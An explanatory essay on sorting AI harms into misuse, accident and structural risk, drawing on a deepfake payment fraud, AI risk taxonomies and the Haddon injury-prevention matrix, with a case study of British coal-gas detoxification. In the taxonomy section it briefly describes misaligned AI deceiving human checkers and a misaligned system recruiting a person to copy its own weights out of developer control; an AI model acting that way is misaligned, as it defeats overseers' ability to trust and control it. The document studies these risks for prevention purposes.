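# Misuse, accident and the Haddon matrix: finding where AI harms can be prevented

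## How AI harms came to be sorted into misuse and accidents

Researchers, companies and governments usually sort AI harms by intent. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as fraud using a cloned voice. An *accident* is harm from an AI system that its makers and users did not intend, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Some reports call accidents malfunctions or system failures. Many authors add *structural risk*, which comes from incentives, competition and institutions more than from one person's intent or one system's fault.

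A fraud in Singapore in March 2025 is plainly misuse. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted one of its finance directors on WhatsApp on 24 March. A fake lawyer then phoned to stress confidentiality, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom call in which the company's chief executive and others were *deepfakes*, meaning synthetic audio, images or video that pass for real people. On 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 from the company's account to a local account that the fraudsters controlled, and they moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong. He realised what had happened only when they asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March. He alerted the bank, which notified the police, and by the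 following day police in the two cities had secured the money.

Calling this misuse directs attention to catching the impostors, punishing them and keeping face-cloning software out of their hands. Those measures are sensible, but they leave out most of what determined how much the company lost. A video call was enough to get a large payment approved, an account was ready to receive it, and a day passed before anyone raised the alarm. A bank and two police forces then moved quickly. The police advice to businesses is mostly about these steps: checking unusual instructions through an established channel, being wary of urgent transfers and ringing the bank at once. Each step is an *intervention point*, a place in the chain of events before or after a harm where some party can act to make the harm less likely or less severe.

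Two other basic terms, *incident* and *hazard*, don't depend on intent. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, and a hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), a set of draft definitions from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), starts from this distinction between actual and potential harm. The OECD counts direct or indirect harm from an AI system's development, use or malfunction, so the Singapore fraud and a driverless crash both qualify. Its list of harms covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

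Safety engineers similarly distinguish losses from the conditions that can produce them, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains in a review of lessons from past disasters. Systems safety uses "accident" as one of its words for the bad outcome itself, which can mislead readers from AI policy, where the word usually means that nobody intended the outcome.

### From two classes to three

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave an early definition of AI accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for instance when designers give a system the wrong objective. Public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly specified goals, but *Concrete Problems* argued that researchers could study accidents more productively as practical engineering problems. Two years later, Miles Brundage and others published *The Malicious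 Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which became a reference work on misuse.

By February 2019, the division into misuse and accidents was familiar enough to attract criticism. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called it a prevailing approach and noted that each category had its own remedies. People worried about misuse debated whether researchers should submit work for review before publishing it, and how to keep powerful capabilities from unethical users. People worried about accidents worked on interpretability, to give humans some insight into what an algorithm is doing, and on robustness, to keep systems from failing catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions.

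Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the misuse and accident perspectives tend to focus only on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The chain is often much longer, and policymakers have more places to act than either perspective suggests. From the misuse perspective, the thing to change is a malicious individual's motives or access, while from the accident perspective it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. A structural perspective starts from the suspicion that changing any one actor would often leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

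Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system, which would make the crash a textbook accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the programme. Better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that changing it usually takes regulation and legal liability that bind every company at once.

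AI can also change the structure around it. Suppose AI made it much easier to track a country's missiles and submarines. That country might doubt that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, which would give even a defensively minded government a reason to escalate early in a crisis. A war could begin this way without anyone misusing AI or any system malfunctioning, and it might be fought without AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said that the plausibility of this scenario was still an open question.

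*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, mainly treats structure as a way of looking at misuse and accidents rather than as a third class of risk. The Uber crash has structural causes and is also, in part, an accident. Someone who spreads misinformation with a language model is misusing it, even if academic incentives to publish helped make the model available to them. On this reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would reduce it.

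Later authors have often treated structure as a class all the same. A legal paper on the European Union's AI law, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), lists accident, misuse and structural risks as a set, with Brundage's report as its reference for misuse and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article as its reference for structure. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risk itself into three connected kinds:

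- antecedent structural causes, where existing social and economic arrangements give rise to the risk;
- antecedent AI system causes, where the technology does;
- harmful feedback loops between the two.

The first two resemble the two directions of influence that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. The loops add the possibility that effects build on each other, and Kilian worries that they could erode trust, shift the balance of power and weaken people's ability to make decisions. The proposed methods are scenario mapping, simulation and foresight exercises, which can help identify what could happen but give little idea of how often it does.

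A more recent structural argument, made in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), is that AI developers may drift toward failure "not through negligence or malice" but through the kind of internal dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters. A company could complete all its safety processes and still drift, because the same dynamics operate inside those processes. The argument relies on a comparison with three historical disasters, so it supports a warning about drift better than an estimate of its likelihood.

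### Three current versions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Deepfake payment fraud belongs in this category. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability, such as fabricated information and flawed code, and the more speculative risk of systems escaping human control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

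"Systemic" is close in meaning to "structural" but not identical. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe were interested in incentives, which can distort the design of a single product. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) A failure with causes like Uber's would presumably count as a malfunction in the 2026 scheme, and readers could not tell from that heading that there was commercial pressure behind it. Bengio and colleagues state that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that a risk may cut across several.

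Google DeepMind's version has four parts. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are concerned with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks, and with harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. Their four areas are:

- *Misuse*: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
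- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving answers that survive human checking although the system has the information to tell that they are wrong.
- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without registering that it will. An AI that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.
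- *Structural risks*: harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safety would have prevented it.

Misalignment and mistakes would both have counted as accidents in the older scheme. They differ in whether the system behaves like an adversary, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same distinction but reserves the word "accident" for cases where harm follows without any person or AI system realising it.

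DeepMind's definitions depend on the developer's intent, so, read literally, they leave no obvious place for a deepfake tool whose maker wanted criminals to use it. That gap may not matter much to a company planning its own defences, but it would matter to a bank. Shah and colleagues say that their scheme is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and real cases will often mix them. They give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, out of the developer's control.

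In *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at MIT, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected other people's categories instead of choosing among them. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and coded most of them on three separate questions. *Entity* records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. *Intent* records whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. Misuse is then one combination of answers, human and intentional, but a risk caused by an AI system pursuing a harmful goal can also be coded as intentional.

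Of the risks in the frameworks, 42 percent are attributed to AI systems and 38 percent to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35 percent. The coders could not place the remaining risks, roughly three in ten, on either side, which is a large share given that most schemes start from this distinction. The percentages show how often each kind of risk appears in the frameworks, not how often the harms happen. Slattery and colleagues have yet to test whether outside coders would sort the same risks in the same way. They also concede that assigning a risk to either a human or an AI system simplifies cases in which the two interact.

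Timing looks like the most useful of the three questions for prevention, but it is measured relative to the release of the AI system. Of the risks, 62 percent fall after deployment and 13 percent before it. Every event in the Singapore fraud, from the WhatsApp message to the recovery of the money, counts as "post-deployment".

### What people use the sorting for

The most obvious use is to assign blame. In November 2026 prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people over an alleged US$129 million fraud that followed a very similar script, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Employees received an email that seemed to come from their chief executive, then a call on which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes face, then payment instructions from a fake lawyer. The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity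 theft and money laundering. Intent is central to such a case because a court has to distinguish a fraudster from an employee who forwarded the wrong instruction in good faith.

Two classes are rather few, even for assigning blame. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the law recognises several grades of fault: intent, oblique intent (where the harm is a known side effect), recklessness, negligence and accident. Engineers who disable an emergency brake, for example, do not fit well under either intent or accident.

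Companies also divide up this work by intent. Shah and colleagues propose security measures against misuse: training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for suspicious use, restricting access and protecting the weights from theft. They recommend ordinary safety engineering against mistakes, including testing, staged deployment and "shields" that verify an action before the system takes it. They leave mistakes outside the scope of their paper, partly because standard engineering practice already works well when there is no adversary. So one group of specialists ends up thinking about attackers and another about reliability. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw the same division among the outside experts whom policymakers consulted. Policymakers worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, which has long dealt with research that can be used for good or harm, while those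 worried about accidents looked to machine-learning scientists and engineers.

The distinction also affects the choice of laws. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators match the rule to the cause, with training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for risks that come from AI systems. Misuse by outsiders tends to lead to criminal law and limits on access, and system failure to product standards and liability. This tidy division may be a reasonable starting point for a legislature with limited time.

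Sorting harms by intent can help identify the culprit, the responsible team or the right statute, but it may not help identify where someone could have stopped the harm. If the company had lost the same US$499,000 because an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, had misread an invoice, there would be no one to prosecute, and a different team would investigate under a different body of law. Yet the money would still have passed through a payment approval, a bank and a receiving account, and somebody would still have had to notice that it was gone. Any of these steps is a *shared intervention point* if one measure there reduces both deliberate and unintended harm. Does sorting harms by intent lead people to overlook measures that would work against both kinds?

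## The Haddon matrix: injury before, during and after the event

The Haddon matrix is a table for working out what contributed to an injury and what could have reduced it. Its rows cover the time before, during and after the event, and its columns cover the person, whatever does the damage, and the surroundings. William Haddon Jr. developed it for highway crashes, and researchers have since applied it to sports injuries and battlefield medicine. Haddon was a physician who in 1966 became the first head of what is now the US road-safety regulator. His field had mostly looked for the person at fault, which resembles sorting AI harms by intent.

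### From bad luck and carelessness to energy

In the first half of the twentieth century, many public health officials thought injuries were too unpredictable for science to prevent, as Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues recount in *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*. The word "accident" helped sustain that view. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, complained that it connoted fate and chance. The *British Medical Journal* banned the word in 2001, according to *Injuries are not accidents* (Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez, 2014). The objection is that "accident" suggests nobody could have prevented the event, which is a separate question from whether anyone intended it.

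In 1949 the epidemiologist John Gordon argued that injuries have patterns, as infectious diseases do. They come in outbreaks and vary with the seasons, over the years, between town and country, and between richer and poorer people. He compared a typhoid outbreak among circus performers with a nightclub fire. In both, the cases clustered sharply at the start, as *From monocausality to systems thinking* describes.

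In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon went further and maintained that no known injury distribution is random. He expected statisticians to object, because they like to illustrate pure chance with the number of horse kicks in a Prussian cavalry regiment. He answered that cavalry and Prussian soldiers did not themselves appear at random in history. The soldiers were at risk because they worked around horses, even if chance may have determined which of them a horse kicked in a given year.

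Carelessness was harder to dismiss, because people often do start the sequence that injures them. Hugh De Haven asked instead why some people survive crashes. He had survived a serious one as a pilot in the First World War, while others had died in milder ones. In 1942 he published an analysis of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet (about 15 to 46 metres). Survival depended on how the force spread across the body and on the conditions of the impact, not on speed alone.

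Someone who stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, so stopping over ten times the distance cuts the average force to a tenth. Stopping from 50 km/h within 10 centimetres averages nearly 100 times the acceleration of gravity, and stopping within a metre averages about 10 times. A well-supported body can take more than 10 times gravity. Baker and Haddon cite the US Air Force researcher John Stapp, who strapped himself in and went from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury, an average of about 20 times gravity. Haddon concluded that a substantial majority of the people dying in vehicle crashes would have lived if their vehicles had held and cushioned them properly.

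Researchers still lacked an equivalent of the germ. Gordon had likened the germ in an infection to a loose board in a home accident. Haddon thought this was a mistake, because people can be injured without a loose board but can't get malaria without the parasite. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson gave a better answer, that living things are injured only through an exchange of energy, which may be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached nearly the same view independently three months later. He added harms such as drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning, which interfere with the body's own use of energy.

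This gave researchers a new way to classify injuries. Doctors once named diseases after their symptoms, as in "infantile paralysis", and regrouped them as they found the causes. Haddon wanted to do the same for injuries. A bullet wound and a chest crushed by a steering column belong together because in both cases the body receives more mechanical energy than it can absorb. He complained that many people still assumed that reducing such injuries mainly meant changing individuals. Electricity was the counterexample, since insulation, fuses, circuit breakers and power lines placed out of reach had accounted for almost all of the reduction in injuries, with little help from public caution.

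### Three phases and four columns

Haddon set out the three phases in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, which he wrote around the end of 1967. The *pre-event* phase includes everything that makes a crash more or less likely, such as drunken driving or a blown tyre. The *event* phase includes everything that determines whether anyone gets hurt, and how badly, once a crash has begun. The *post-event* phase includes everything that affects whether the injured survive and how well they recover.

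He accepted that preventing crashes was important, but thought it far too narrow as a strategy. More than a thousand Americans a week were dying on the roads. He estimated that at least one car in five would at some time be in a crash that injured someone who hit its interior, and that about one in thirty would hit a pedestrian hard enough to injure or kill. The estimates were rough, but they made it hard for carmakers to argue that they needn't design for crashes because crashes shouldn't happen.

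The columns come from the epidemiology of infectious disease. Salio, Pirisi and colleagues (2022), in *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response*, describe the usual four:

- *Host*: the person at risk of injury.
- *Injury agent and vehicle*: the energy that does the damage and the thing that carries it to the host. In a crash the injury agent is kinetic energy and the vehicle is, conveniently, the car. A hot rivet is a vehicle of thermal energy.
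- *Physical environment*: the setting, such as the road and what stands beside it.
- *Social environment*: the laws and norms that apply there.

Haddon's simplest version had an extra row at the bottom for the resulting damage and a single column for the environment, which he often split into physical and sociocultural parts. He insisted on the distinction between injury agent and vehicle. For example, someone trying to control malaria needs to distinguish the parasite from the mosquito, because many of the best measures act on the mosquito. He used the epidemiologists' word "vector" for living carriers such as the mosquito, and his examples included wild animals and assassins.

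### One crash in twelve cells

Suppose a driver who has been drinking misses a bend at night and hits a pole. The table below lists factors that could change how bad the outcome is. Most entries come from Haddon, Baker and Haddon, and a similar table in *A life course approach to injury prevention*.

| | Host (the driver) | Injury agent and vehicle (kinetic energy, the car) | Physical environment | Social environment |
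|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-event** | Alcohol, speed, inexperience | Brakes, tyres, headlights, the view from the driver's seat | Design, surface and signing of the bend | Drink-driving laws, speed limits, staged licences for new drivers, vehicle inspection |
| **Event** | Whether the driver is wearing a belt; fragile bones | Belts, airbags, a steering column that gives way, doors that stay shut | A pole that breaks away, a guardrail, the distance from road to pole | Safety standards for cars and roadsides; local habits of belt use |
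| **Post-event** | Age and general health | A fuel tank that doesn't leak or catch fire; how easily rescuers can get the driver out | Distance to a suitable hospital; a way to call for help | Training and equipment rules for ambulances; organised trauma care |

The police would probably attribute this crash to alcohol, and fairly so. In studies that Baker and Haddon cite, between half and three quarters of drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking. But alcohol is only one entry in one of the matrix's twelve cells. If the driver had been sober and the brakes had failed instead, the entries in the event row would be the same. Baker and Haddon point out that airbags and well-designed guardrails can save lives whether a crash happens because the driver is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, or because a tyre bursts or the road is icy.

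They conclude from this that measures should be chosen by how much they reduce deaths and injuries, not by the importance of the cause they address. Psychological and cultural factors may well start many crashes, but it doesn't follow that screening drivers psychologically is a good use of money. A weak remedy for a major cause can easily do less good than a strong remedy that acts later in the sequence of events.

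Crash records are also an unreliable guide to causes. Haddon noted that ordinary crash statistics rarely listed vehicle faults, but that investigators had seldom examined the vehicles properly. Death rates were lower where authorities inspected vehicles, though those places may be safer for other reasons. Still, if investigators record driver error without seriously checking the brakes, they will attribute many crashes to drivers.

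Event-phase protection also has gaps. Early airbags worked only in frontal and front-corner collisions, and some guardrails had spear-like ends that skewered cars instead of deflecting them. Protection also depends on who the host is. If the car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian becomes the host and the airbag doesn't help. Sharp ridges on the front of the car matter instead, and Haddon asked his audience to look at passing cars and decide which shape they would rather be hit by.

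The post-event row was the most neglected at the time. Haddon quotes a survey of 133 American cities and towns, which found that 38 percent had no agency controlling who could set up ambulance services. Of those who replied to a question about training in removing injured people from wrecked vehicles, 76 percent knew of none. Haddon guessed that poor emergency care caused tens of thousands of deaths a year, but admitted that nobody knew the number.

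### The ten strategies

Haddon also developed a list of strategies, which he considered in many respects more satisfactory than the matrix. It reached its mature form for injuries in "On the Escape of Tigers", a short piece that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *Technology Review* published in 1970 and several other journals reprinted. "Tigers" was about harmful transfers of energy, in everything from hurricanes and lightning to the cuts and bruises of daily life. By 1980 Haddon had extended the list to hazards of every kind, including germs, oil spills and governments that wage war. Haddon's ten strategies, with examples mostly his own, are:

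1. Don't create the hazard: refrain from producing plutonium.
2. Create less of it: put less lead in paint.
3. Keep an existing hazard from getting loose: bolt the roof of a mine.
4. Slow its release or spread it out: fit brakes or a shut-off valve.
5. Keep it apart from people in time or space: build pavements, or evacuate a town.
6. Put a physical barrier in between: wear surgical gloves.
7. Change the hazard's basic qualities: set the slats of a crib too close together to strangle a child.
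8. Make the person or object more resistant: immunise people, or strengthen buildings against earthquakes.
9. Begin to counter the damage: free trapped miners.
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate: provide reconstructive surgery, or rebuild after a fire.

Filling in the matrix requires thinking about when a measure would work and what it would act on. The list is a more direct prompt for ways of acting, and it can produce several options for one object, such as the pole in the crash above. Baker and Haddon suggest that highway engineers can remove such a structure, move it farther from the road, cover it with something compressible such as a row of oil drums, or replace it with one that yields when a car hits it. Engineers can do any of these without knowing why the driver left the road.

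In *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, Runyan and Baker (2009) see particular value in not creating the hazard, because people so often take a hazard's existence for granted. For instance, a manufacturer can decline to make a dangerous toy or a certain type of handgun. This may also be the most contentious strategy, since it removes the benefits people wanted from the product.

The list runs roughly from cause to consequence, but earlier measures are not necessarily better. Before the polio vaccine, parents and officials tried to keep children away from swimming pools and crowds. Vaccination comes later on the list, because the virus may still reach a vaccinated child, but it worked far better.

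### Passive and active measures

Another advantage of vaccination was that children did not have to keep changing their behaviour. In the early 1960s, Haddon introduced the term *active measure* for one that works only if the people it protects do something, often repeatedly, and *passive measure* for one that works without their doing anything. Telling households to boil their water is active, while purifying the public supply is passive. Many measures fall in between.

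Seat belts show how much this can matter. An American television campaign encouraged people to wear them with professionally made messages, and would have cost about seven million dollars to run nationally. Researchers tested it in a town with two cable systems by showing the messages on one of them. Viewers saw the messages many times but wore their belts no more than before. Carmakers then added buzzers and warning lights to 1972 models, with no substantial effect, because most people found ways round them. The 1974 models would not start until the people in front had handled their belts in the right order. About half the drivers of those cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock. Baker and Haddon, who report all three results, consider this a substantial improvement, although nearly half the drivers still avoided wearing a belt.

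If a fraction *p* of people use a safety device that prevents a fraction *e* of deaths among its users, it prevents roughly *p* × *e* of deaths overall, assuming that users and non-users face the same risk. A belt that prevented 80 percent of deaths among wearers would prevent only 20 percent overall if a quarter of people wore it. A device half as effective that worked automatically in every car would prevent 40 percent. Runyan and Baker explain that passive measures have this advantage because they don't rely on people's knowledge, their willingness to change, or their doing the right thing correctly every time.

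Passive measures usually do better in public health, and Haddon based this claim more on the consistent experience of health agencies than on controlled comparisons. He allowed that measures aimed at individuals have a place if they reduce the damage enough. Passive measures can also spread slowly. New models make up a small share of the cars on the road, so even a device in every new car takes many years to reach most drivers.

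A passive measure shifts the work from the protected person to a manufacturer, a utility or a government. Manufacturers may not welcome this, so an argument about causes can also be an argument about who pays. By 1980, for example, the US government had spent more than twelve years in conflict over whether to require automatic crash protection, with carmakers arguing that safety was the individual's responsibility. Haddon, who was not neutral as president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, thought this amounted to blaming the victim.

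### Lives saved and cells left empty

Early estimates of the benefits of event-phase measures were large. Preliminary research suggested that energy-absorbing steering assemblies were cutting injuries and deaths among drivers by 70 to 80 percent, and Swedish research found that belts with an upper-body strap could reduce deaths by as much as 80 percent. Haddon reported both figures when the equipment was new, and benefits that large probably did not hold up in full across everyday traffic.

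The best-known overall figure, which Sleet and colleagues cite, is an official estimate that vehicle safety technologies saved 328,551 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2002. Analysts at the road-safety regulator modelled this number by combining records of fatal crashes with estimates of how much each technology lowers the risk of death, then calculating how many more people would have died without the equipment. Any error in the effectiveness estimates carries over into the total, and its last few digits mean very little.

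Sleet and colleagues credit the whole total to federal standards that applied Haddon's approach. That seems too generous, because the count starts in 1960, but the two Safety Acts behind the standards date from 1966, and American carmakers had introduced improved laminated windscreens in 1965. Even if the true figure were a third lower, it would still be more than 200,000 people.

Nobody could have got such an estimate from the matrix itself. An entry in a cell means that someone thinks a factor matters or a measure might help, but it doesn't show how much. Salio and colleagues, for example, used the matrix to plan first-line trauma care in war zones. Their ten experts produced 148 items, sorted them into cells and marked ten as priorities. The resulting table organises expert judgement, which can be very useful to a planner, but it does not measure how many patients any item would save.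 *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, which applies the matrix to terrorist bombings of subways, describes it as a brainstorming tool.

Haddon called both the matrix and the ten strategies aids to thinking, not formulas for particular cases. He also said that they do not centre on causation. Dairies can pasteurise milk without knowing which germs are in it, and police can evacuate the streets around a burning chemical plant before anyone has identified the fumes. Knowing the causes often helps, but people can sometimes reduce the damage without fully understanding them. Someone still has to test whether a measure works.

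The matrix can at least help researchers see where they have tested and where they haven't. Vriend, Gouttebarge and colleagues (2017), in *Intervention Strategies Used in Sport Injury Prevention Studies*, collected 155 studies of measures against acute sports injuries, 43 percent of them randomised trials, and sorted them into a modified matrix. They split the injury agent's column into the rules of the sport and its equipment, and limited the post-event phase to preventing repeat injuries. The studies fell into the cells as follows:

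| Target of the measure | Pre-event | Event | Post-event | Several phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | 79 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Rules | 5 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Equipment | 2 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Setting | 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Several targets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About half of the studies tried to change athletes before the event, mostly through training programmes. Only one tried to teach them how to fall and land, a skill for the event itself. No study tested a rule that would apply after an injury, such as allowing free substitutions so that a doctor could examine a player off the field.

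Some gaps may be reasonable. Rugby players collide constantly, so it makes sense that rugby researchers have looked more at protective equipment and rules, while football researchers have concentrated on training. A cell with many studies also doesn't necessarily contain many good ideas. For example, five of the studies in the "setting" row examined what happened when ice hockey leagues allowed body checking at a younger age.

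The review is only weak evidence for passive measures. In some cells, including changes to rules, at least three quarters of the studies found a statistically significant effect, compared with between a quarter and three quarters of those on athlete training and protective equipment. But these cells contain few studies, many of the rules required players to wear something, and Vriend and colleagues did not assess the studies for bias or set out to judge which measures work. Controlled trials made up at most 17 percent of the studies on rules and settings. A researcher can assign some teams to a training programme and others to none, but a national federation usually changes its rules for everyone at once, so the measures that protect the most people may also be the hardest to test.

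## When one measure prevents both deliberate and unintended injury

Haddon's matrix has no column for intent, but injury researchers divided their field by it. Unintentional injuries happen through mishap or negligence, as in most crashes, falls and drownings. They account for about three quarters of injury deaths, according to *Unintentional Injury Burden in Hong Kong* (Tang, Bedford and colleagues, 2021). Intentional injuries are those people inflict on purpose, on others or themselves. The best evidence that one measure can reduce both comes from Britain in the 1960s and 1970s, when a change in the household gas supply removed a common cause of accidental death and the most common means of suicide.

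### Two fields for similar injuries

Specialists in violence tend to focus on people and their choices, and so on poverty, discrimination and where people live (Cohen, Miller and colleagues, 2003, *Bridging the gap*), while specialists in unintentional injury tend to focus on how people interact with objects, and so on equipment and design. The politics also differ, because gun control provokes arguments that safer playground equipment does not. According to the National Academies, an influential American report in 1985, *Injury in America*, brought separate areas of research together into a single field. Eighteen years later, Cohen and colleagues found that the two groups of specialists still worked largely separately.

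They accepted that knowing about intent can help with prevention, but thought the separation had become wasteful. Americans lost more years of productive life to injuries than to heart disease, stroke and cancer combined. Yet the federal government spent about $380 million on injury research, divided among unintentional injury, homicide and suicide, compared with $2.6 billion on cancer research. Data collection was also split. Most surveillance systems record how an injury happened regardless of intent, but the National Safety Council's standard compendium of injury deaths covered only unintentional ones.

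The two fields also share causes. Alcohol or other drugs were involved in more than half of American homicides, and alcohol was involved in about half of fatal crashes and 40 percent of deaths in house fires. A programme that reduced heavy drinking might therefore look only moderately useful to someone who counted just the deliberate deaths or just the unintended ones, but very useful to someone who counted both.

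But Cohen and colleagues' figures for 1996 also suggest a limit to the argument. Firearms caused 63 percent of intentional injury deaths and only 2 percent of unintentional ones. People in motor vehicles made up 43 percent of unintentional deaths and almost none of the intentional ones, so a better airbag prevents very few homicides or suicides. Poisoning was more evenly spread, at 14 percent of unintentional deaths and 10 percent of intentional ones. Measures that prevent both are therefore probably concentrated in a few kinds of injury. Cohen and colleagues didn't test whether joining the fields would prevent more injuries, and called for an analysis of the costs and benefits.

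### Carbon monoxide in British homes

British homes once burned coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Someone could die because a pipe leaked or because they had turned on the tap on purpose. From the late 1950s the gas industry gradually moved to gas made from oil and then to natural gas, mainly because they were cheaper. The new supply contained little or no carbon monoxide. The switch changed the hazard's basic qualities, which is one of Haddon's ten strategies, for everyone with a gas connection.

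The table gives deaths in England and Wales. The gas suicide figures from 1970 onwards and the accident figures come from ministers' answers in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1966, 1981). The suicide totals come from *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988), which puts gas at 40 percent of all suicides in 1963.

| Year | Accidental gas poisoning | Suicide by gas | All suicides |
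|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1,400 | about 2,300 | 5,714 |
| 1970 | 262 | 511 | |
| 1975 | 64 | 23 | 3,693 |
| 1979 | 114 | 9 | |

Between 1963 and 1975, gas suicides fell by about 99 percent and accidental gas deaths by about 95 percent. The 1963 accident figure covers all gases and vapours, so the true fall in accidental deaths was probably a little smaller. Even so, accidents account for roughly two fifths of the total reduction in deaths, a benefit that anyone who treated the new gas supply purely as suicide prevention would have missed.

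Accidental gas deaths fell from over 1,300 in 1963 to 441 in 1968 even though domestic use of gas doubled (Hansard, 1970), so deaths per unit of gas fell by about five sixths. Gas deaths of undetermined intent also fell, from 38 in 1970 to seven in 1975. The new gas therefore prevented deaths even where officials could not have told whether they were deliberate or accidental.

The evidence that less toxic gas caused the fall in suicides is also strong. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides declined in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the supply. He concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have produced that pattern. Over the same period, suicides were rising in most other European countries.

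The new supply had drawbacks. There were 156 gas explosions in homes in 1968, compared with fewer than 100 a year in the early 1960s, though most seem not to have injured anyone. Accidental poisoning also continued, because natural gas contains no carbon monoxide but can produce it when it burns with too little air, for example when a flue is blocked. In 1979 there were 114 accidental deaths and nine suicides. Officials had changed their coding system that year, but the minister said this could not wholly explain the rise in accidents since 1978. The remaining deaths were almost entirely due to faulty appliances and poor ventilation, which needed a separate remedy.

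### Whether people turned to other methods

An obvious objection is that people who intend harm will find another way. Criminologists call this *displacement*, the move to another target, tool or method after one is blocked, and suicide researchers usually call it method substitution. It hardly arises with accidents, because nobody is trying to cause the harm.

In the totals above, annual suicides by methods other than gas rose by around 240 between 1963 and 1975, from about 3,400 to 3,700, while gas suicides fell by more than 2,200. Even if every additional death was a case of substitution, these deaths offset only about a tenth of the fall.

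The starting year makes a difference, however. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) finds that the rate of suicide by other methods in England and Wales rose by 28 percent. The paper dates the intervention to 1958, so its comparison probably includes several years in which that rate was rising before most of the carbon monoxide had gone.

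Totals can also hide substitution in particular groups. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) reports that a rise in overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths among women and younger men. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicides by every other method declined, even though doctors prescribed dangerous sedatives and antidepressants to them more often than to younger men. Gunnell and colleagues suggest that the effect of restricting a method depends on how popular it was and on whether people have an alternative they find acceptable.

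It is also possible that suicides by other methods would have risen anyway. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by other methods from 1955 to 1980. Two series that both rise over time often correlate, so this doesn't establish that unemployment was the cause, but unemployment is a plausible alternative explanation to substitution.

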